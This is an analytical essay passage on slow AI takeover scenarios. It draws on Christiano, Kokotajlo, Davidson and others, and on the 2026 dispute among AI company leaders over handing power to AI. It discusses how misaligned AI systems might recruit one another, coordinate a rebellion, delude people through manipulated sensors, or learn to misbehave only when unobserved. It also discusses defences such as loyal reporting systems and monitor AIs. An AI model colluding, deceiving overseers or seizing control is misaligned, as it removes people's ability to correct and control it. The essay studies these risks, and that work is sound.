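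The threat of withdrawal still limits what an AI can do, because people depend on some of its services more than others. A city could manage without AI-written advertising indefinitely, but without running water for only a few days. An AI could therefore count on keeping only what people can't do without, which is also what they have most reason to guard.

People can pay for reserves here too, by keeping trained staff and manual controls. Christiano thought that reducing dependence enough to survive a chain of failures would take a large, deliberate effort and might be very expensive. If human backups add 2% to a port's costs, ships will go to a cheaper port. A rule covering every port in a country would remove that disadvantage among them, much as capital requirements stop banks from competing by holding no reserves, but foreign ports could still undercut them.

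### Who moves first?

One rebellious AI would gain little power in an economy full of other AI systems. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that the others would oppose it, report it or help people correct the problem. He compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable outcomes: either every system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel too.

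Moving from holding resources in trust to controlling them is risky for AI systems if they have to recruit one another. Suppose one system needs 20 allies and has to ask each of them. If one system in ten is loyal and would report the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If half the systems are loyal, the chance is about one in a million. Even a modest loyal minority is therefore a good defence against a plot that depends on recruitment.

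This defence is weaker if the AI systems are similar. If the 20 allies are copies of only four models, and copies of a model always respond alike, the chance that nobody reports the plot rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Copies might not need to ask each other, since each could guess the others' choices from its own inclinations. Having many AI companies might not help much either. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that hundreds of companies would all train their AI with similar methods and data.

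A shock could provide the signal. Christiano's example is a war, which makes it harder for people to notice and respond to problems. A few systems begin to misbehave, the others see people losing control, and more join in. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems need to misbehave before others join. But an AI that expected to share the gains anyway would do best to let others take the risk, and if they all reasoned this way, none would start.

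The AI systems also might not agree to share. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the 2025 discussion, thought that several superintelligent systems would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils if none of them was on people's side. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by betraying the rest and helping people in return for, say, 80% of future resources, instead of splitting everything three ways. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither check nor enforce such a deal, so the AI would break it once it no longer needed them.

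Tom Davidson thought people might be better placed to make deals than the AIs. People have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, whereas a system breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some leverage after the takeover. Davidson's argument is stronger for AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, because courts can still enforce a contract against them.

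The sensor story avoids much of this difficulty. Christiano said that its AI systems were not all on one side and competed constantly, for instance over which burger chain got more customers. But many of them would benefit if people were deluded, so they might delude people without an explicit agreement. A commenter asked why an inspector AI would not expose the scheme and collect a large reward. Christiano agreed that people would train AI systems to do exactly that if the systems could explain the danger in terms people understood. The story therefore requires a plan that does not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out the catch. Christiano regarded this as one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions. It is a demanding assumption, because an inspector would have to convince people of only one part of the plan to start an investigation.

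### What people can build in the meantime

In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, an October 2026 debate with Shapira, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman argued that a slow takeoff gives people accidents to learn from. He expects security failures to do harm without causing extinction, which gives people chances to fight back and stop. Shapira objected that Korman was imagining somebody with a big red button at each AI company, and said he couldn't see who that was. Korman answered that another company could raise the alarm, and that if OpenAI could no longer stop its system, the president could send drones to destroy it.

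Drones would be a workable last resort against one data centre, but much less useful against AI systems that ran the ports, the grid and perhaps the drones themselves.

AI systems can learn from accidents as well. Christiano said in his talk that a system penalized for taking over a server might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. He did not know which was more likely. He added that even the takeover of a whole country could become a training example, from which the next generation of systems might conclude that they had to "think really, truly big". In his 2019 essay, he also warned that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting.

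People could also stockpile defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this argument against the ending of *AI 2027*, in which a bioweapon kills almost everyone. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

Kokotajlo agreed that preparation could defeat any particular attack, as long as a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence did the preparing. But he expected one project to be too far ahead. He feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, perhaps because the leader would sabotage its defences or think of an attack it had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back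 by more than that.

Davidson replied that six months mattered little if building the physical equipment for a takeover took years. He is probably right about a slow takeoff, because the runner-up would have those years too. However, he assumes that the runner-up's AI is on people's side.

Demski objected that people would be relying on AI to design the defences. If the best systems were allied against them, those systems could fail to produce the one defence that mattered, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson thought people might be able to detect this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and investigate if the AI had missed a good idea. Kokotajlo doubted that such an omission would prove anything. He said experts could easily name ten things OpenAI ought to do to avoid gaining too much unaccountable power, and OpenAI might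 be doing none of them, but people do not agree that this makes it evil. Finnveden thought that a company whose staff were nearly all determined to build defences would have much more influence over its AI than the public has over OpenAI.

People might have time to prepare defences and still not do it. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Even defences that work may only postpone defeat. One participant observed that even if France's power grid could withstand superhuman hackers, France would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

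### Exchanging speed for a weak response

The replies to all three obstacles assume that people respond poorly for years, letting their own skills lapse, installing similar AI systems everywhere, and repairing each failure without asking whether the whole approach is safe. In their comparison of takeover stories, Clarke and Martin explain that fast stories assume AI improves too quickly for anyone to react, while slow stories instead assume strong competitive pressure to keep deploying AI and a response too weak to stop it.

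Someone who argues that an AI could take over slowly therefore has a different burden of proof, which is to explain why years of accidents would not make companies and governments stop.

Clarke and Martin think this is hard to explain if the accidents are frequent and keep getting worse. They compare it to an alternative history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where the weapons offered a temporary advantage, and destroyed the world in the 1950s. In reality, both countries came to treat them as too dangerous for ordinary use.

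If each serious accident has a fixed chance of leading people to stop for good, the chance that they eventually stop depends heavily on how many accidents there are.

| Serious accidents before a takeover is possible | Chance that deployment continues if each accident has a 10% chance of stopping it | Chance that deployment continues if each accident has a 30% chance of stopping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
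| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

Real accidents would not be independent. Each one might make people angrier, or people might get used to them, as they get used to warnings in the sensor story. By the end of that story, people can train a watchdog AI to find something frightening in any factory, and they no longer know which warnings to believe.

Quick repairs can reduce the number of accidents without removing their cause. Clarke and Martin discuss how far case-by-case fixes can make an AI safe. If the fixes hardly work, early disasters may keep people from ever deploying the most dangerous systems. If they work completely, there is no takeover. The danger is greatest when they work well enough to keep people confident and then stop working. At the table's higher chance that each accident stops deployment, repairs that cut serious accidents from five to one would raise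 the chance that deployment continues from 17% to 70%.

This makes the sensor story easier to defend than the story of influence-seeking systems. Clarke and Martin read the influence-seeking story as including an escalating series of disasters, so it needs stronger competitive pressure to explain why people carry on despite them.

The speed of takeoff also matters. Christiano set the sensor story in a world that goes from slightly strange to unrecognizable in about three years, and said it would be much less frightening if the change took far longer, because people would have time to solve the problem. In his 2019 essay, he wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, the same failures would happen inside one AI laboratory instead of across the economy. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of takeover within three years, which leaves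 little time for AI to take over the running of ports and power grids first.

### The dispute over a "handover"

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let AI make society's decisions. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes a report by the news site Axios that escalated the dispute. According to Axios, some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, believed that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice" was a terrible sales pitch.

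Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished AI governing society from AI doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

The distinction is sound for any one task, but less so for many tasks together. A few thousand separate contracts could give AI a country's ports, grid and hospitals, even though nobody would sign a single contract that did so. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* mentions a February interview in which Amodei favoured handing decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. He may well be right that AI would save lives there, but those are also the cases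 in which switching it off would do the most harm.

The dispute is some evidence of political resistance, since no chief executive involved was willing to defend a permanent handover, but it is weak evidence that delegation will stay reversible. Amodei complained that some chief executives say AI should be just a tool but do nothing different in their products. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that bet most heavily on AI have been the most successful. The slow stories assume this competitive pressure.

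Anthropic's own work shows how far delegation can go while people can still reverse it. Claude writes most of the company's code, but engineers direct and review the work, so they could presumably take it back, though they would then fall behind their rivals. Amodei said the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but The Straits Times points out that he did not say where the limit should be.

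Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor who works on alignment at OpenAI, has proposed that people stay in control by having trustworthy AI systems monitor the others and remain more capable than them. People would use that advantage to keep untrustworthy systems too weak to endanger the world. He had said earlier, in the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, that some detection would always be necessary if a small fraction of AI systems were misaligned. If the proposal worked, a rebel AI would find it harder to recruit allies and overcome defences, because most of the systems it approached would report it and the most capable ones would be working for people.

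Barak does not think the current path leads there; he expects that people would quickly lose control. His proposal needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, which he does not know how to set or enforce. Speed matters because defences take time to install. Suppose trustworthy systems are 12 months ahead at today's pace, and each new defence takes six months to install. If progress becomes four times as fast and the gap in ability stays the same, the lead shrinks to three months and the defence arrives too late. According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks the means of slowing down may already be too weak, and he wants companies to slow down now so that they can build better ones for later.

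In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo describes a plan to keep the whole transition reversible, which includes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A country might therefore keep the legal right to take back every port and power station but have very few people left who knew how to run one.
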